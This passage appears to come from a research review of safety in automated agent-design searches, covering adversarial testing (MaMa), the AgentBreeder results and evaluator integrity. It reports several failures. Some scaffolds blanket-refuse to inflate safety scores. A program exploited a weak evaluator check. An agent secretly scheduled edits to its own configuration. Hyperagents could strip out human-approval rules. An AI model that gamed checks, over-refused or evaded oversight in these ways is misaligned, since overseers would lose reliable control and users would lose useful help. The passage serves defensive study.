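| Reading | Most capable | 79.0 | 78.0 | 46.4 | 88.0 |
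| Reading | Safest | 62.0 | 78.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| Multi-task | Most capable | 85.2 | 81.6 | 54.0 | 81.2 |
| Multi-task | Safest | 84.0 | 81.6 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| Science | Most capable | 39.2 | 32.4 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| Science | Safest | 31.2 | 32.4 | 95.2 | 49.6 |
| Science | Best balance | 36.8 | 32.4 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

Rosser and Foerster report that safety rose by an average of 79.4% while capability stayed the same or improved. That figure is a relative increase over the safest starting scaffold, and the absolute gains are 45, 44 and 8 percentage points. The claim about capability doesn't hold for reading, where the safest scaffold scored 16 points below the best starting one. The multi-task search found a scaffold that was much safer and about as capable, though somewhat less helpful.

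When the search optimised only capability, safety still improved slightly, so leaving safety out of the score does not always cause a loss of refusals like the one in AFlow. Rosser and Foerster also searched for unsafe scaffolds and conclude that scaffolding may be more likely to weaken a model's defences than to strengthen them. But the worst scaffold they found gave unsafe replies to 81.6% of prompts, compared with 76.8% for the worst starting scaffold, and this difference is within the margin of error.

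### Testing each design with an adversary

A fixed set of prompts may miss weaknesses that are specific to one design. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, extend AFlow with a second model that attacks every new design. The designs are teams of agents that use tools, for example to plan trips or write code. The attacker takes over one agent in the team by replacing its instructions. The search tries to maximise

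$$E\left[q(a)+\eta\,s(a^*)\right]$$

where $q(a)$ is the quality of design $a$'s work when nobody attacks it, $s(a^*)$ is its safety under the strongest attack, and $\eta$ is the weight given to safety, set to 1 in the experiments. Nobody can compute the strongest possible attack, so the attacker tries 25 and learns from the most successful ones. The designing model then sees the top five and revises the design.

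A language model rates safety from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. The table shows the average rating under the five strongest attacks. The column without attacks shows the average rating of the five least safe runs out of 25.

| Task | Starting design, no attack | Starting design, attacked | MaMa's design, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
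| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

The starting designs already had common protections, such as giving each agent only the tools it needed. MaMa's designs were much safer under attack and did their tasks about as well or better. They often required one agent to order an action, another to draft it and a third to approve it, so one compromised agent could not act alone.

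The improvement carried over to attacks with a specific goal, which Nöther and colleagues scored with fixed rules instead of a language model. The success rate of these attacks fell from 56% to 17% in travel planning and from 47% to 25% in code generation. When attackers hid instructions in the output of tools, MaMa's designs did much better in travel planning and personal assistant tasks, but no better in code generation.

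These tests cover only the attacks that the adversary finds, so the worst case may be less safe than the score suggests. They measure what happens when one agent in a team turns harmful, so they might not reveal a design flaw that causes harm without an attack.

### When the safety score becomes the target

When safety is part of the score, a search can also find scaffolds that score higher on safety without being safer. In AgentBreeder, Rosser and Foerster found that some scaffolds refused any question outside their own subject, which made harmful replies rare but also made the agent much less useful. The safest science scaffold was one example, and its helpfulness score of 49.6 on a benchmark that the search had not used revealed the problem. They excluded such scaffolds when choosing the best ones. Adding helpfulness to the search's score would discourage blanket refusals, but they would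 then need another independent test to check for new ways to raise the score without improving the agent.

MaMa's safety judge agreed well with human ratings on 50 randomly chosen runs, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement could be lower for the winning designs, because the search favours designs that the judge rates highly, including any that it overrates. In one of MaMa's designs, for example, if a compromised agent sends spam, the other agents notice and send an apology. This may be sensible, but it could also raise the judge's rating of a run in which the harm has already happened. The attacks scored by fixed rules are therefore important evidence that the gains are real.

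Whether safety tests keep unsafe scaffolds out of a search also depends on how the search combines safety and capability scores. MaMa adds its quality and safety scores, so a one-point gain in quality can make up for a one-point loss in safety. AgentBreeder's Pareto front can keep a very unsafe scaffold as a parent if it is the most capable in its group. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* suggests using safety tests to validate each agent before it can produce the next one. If those tests required a minimum safety score, an agent that scored below it could not produce the next one, however capable it was.

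Luck still affects whether an agent reaches a minimum score. If an agent must refuse at least 90 of 100 harmful requests and its true refusal rate is 88%, it will pass about a third of the time. If a search produces ten such agents, about three will enter the archive, where their descendants can inherit the weakness. Retesting an agent with new requests before it becomes a parent would reduce this problem.

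### Records and evaluators that the agent can't change

Safety tests and human reviewers both need reliable information about what an agent did. AgentDiscover, which Farahbakhsh and colleagues released in October 2026, keeps the agent's own account separate from what the system observed. The agent states which earlier programs it built on, while ordinary code uses the session log to record which programs the agent retrieved. The server also identifies which session made each request without relying on what the agent says.

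Similar records would help with scaffold searches such as Meta Agent Search, where auditors could not trace which designs came from which earlier ones. The records would show which earlier designs could have been the source of a flaw, but not which one was, because an agent may retrieve a program and ignore it, or write a similar flaw from memory.

AgentDiscover also runs each submitted program on a separate copy in its own container, and the agent can never access the evaluator's files. This wasn't enough to prevent cheating. In one task the researchers took from earlier work, the evaluator didn't check the length of the output. A program that returned only two data points scored 0.926, while the best score after they fixed the evaluator was 0.795.

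Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate and halt the rest. The removal of the markers shows that such an evaluator also needs information that the agent can't modify. For example, the sandbox could keep its own list of the tools that actually ran.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a system with all its safeguards outside the editable scaffold. These include a check that rejects edits to anything other than the scaffold and a scan of test runs for signs of cheating. The paper also recommends reviewing the final code before use.

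### Oversight that continues during the search

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2025), Sheth, Wehner and colleagues argue that open-ended systems need continuous testing. They define the risk of a new product $A$ as $R_t(A)=E[h(A)\mid M_t]$, where $h$ is the harm it causes and $M_t$ is what an observer has learned by time $t$. A product counts as safe if this risk is below a chosen limit. But one safe product doesn't guarantee that later ones will be safe, especially when the system is meant to produce things the observer can't predict. In a scaffold search, the approval of an agent from iteration 10 is little evidence that its descendants in iteration 50 are safe.

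According to one report, an agent called OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file, and its user noticed the change in behaviour only after two weeks. A DGM run also takes about two weeks, so a review at the end could find a problem just as late.

Sheth and colleagues' recommendations include letting people decide which products the system may build on, limiting how much can change in one step, and testing safety throughout the run. AFlow limits each step by allowing only one modification per round, although many small changes can still add up to a large one. Since people can't review everything, Sheth and colleagues also suggest automatic monitors that take little compute and pass suspicious cases to more capable reviewers.

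Suppose a search makes 192 single-edit changes a day, and 5% of them, or about ten, are flawed. At the error rates Wang, Zhang and Shao measured on published searches, the auditor they tested would flag about seven of the flawed changes and eleven harmless ones. People would have to read about 19 changes a day instead of 192, but the auditor would miss two or three flawed ones. With larger changes, there would be many more false alarms.

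Sheth and colleagues also argue that a system can't maximise speed, novelty and safety at the same time. They support this with examples rather than measurements, but MaMa's results are consistent with it. Its designs became safer without getting worse at their tasks, but the search needed 25 attack runs per design.

### When the improvement procedure is editable

Hyperagents can edit their own improvement procedure, which makes several of these safeguards harder to apply. A sandbox, however, works the same way whichever part of the code an agent edits. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran hyperagents in sandboxes with limits on time, memory and network access, hid the test tasks and kept human oversight. They warn that their safeguards may become "increasingly strained or infeasible" as such systems grow more capable.

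Reviewers have to consider both edits to the task agent, which affect how the current agent works, and edits to the meta agent, which affect what future agents will look like. A safety test of the task agent can miss a flaw in the meta agent, so testers would also have to let the meta agent produce new agents and examine those. The notes that hyperagents leave for later generations also need review, because they influence future edits even though they aren't part of any program.

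It also becomes harder to trace flaws and roll them back reliably. A hyperagent can consult the whole archive, so its flaws may not come from its parent. If reviewers find a flaw in a meta agent, they may have to discard every agent it produced, including those whose own code looks sound.

Another problem is that the meta agent can adapt to safety tests. Hiding the final test tasks prevents it from learning their answers, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it can still exploit weaknesses in the tasks used for the search. If the search scores include safety, it can also exploit weaknesses in the safety tests.

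An approval step has to stay outside the code that the system can edit. If the rule for picking parents had required human approval, the hyperagents that were allowed to rewrite the rule could have removed that requirement.
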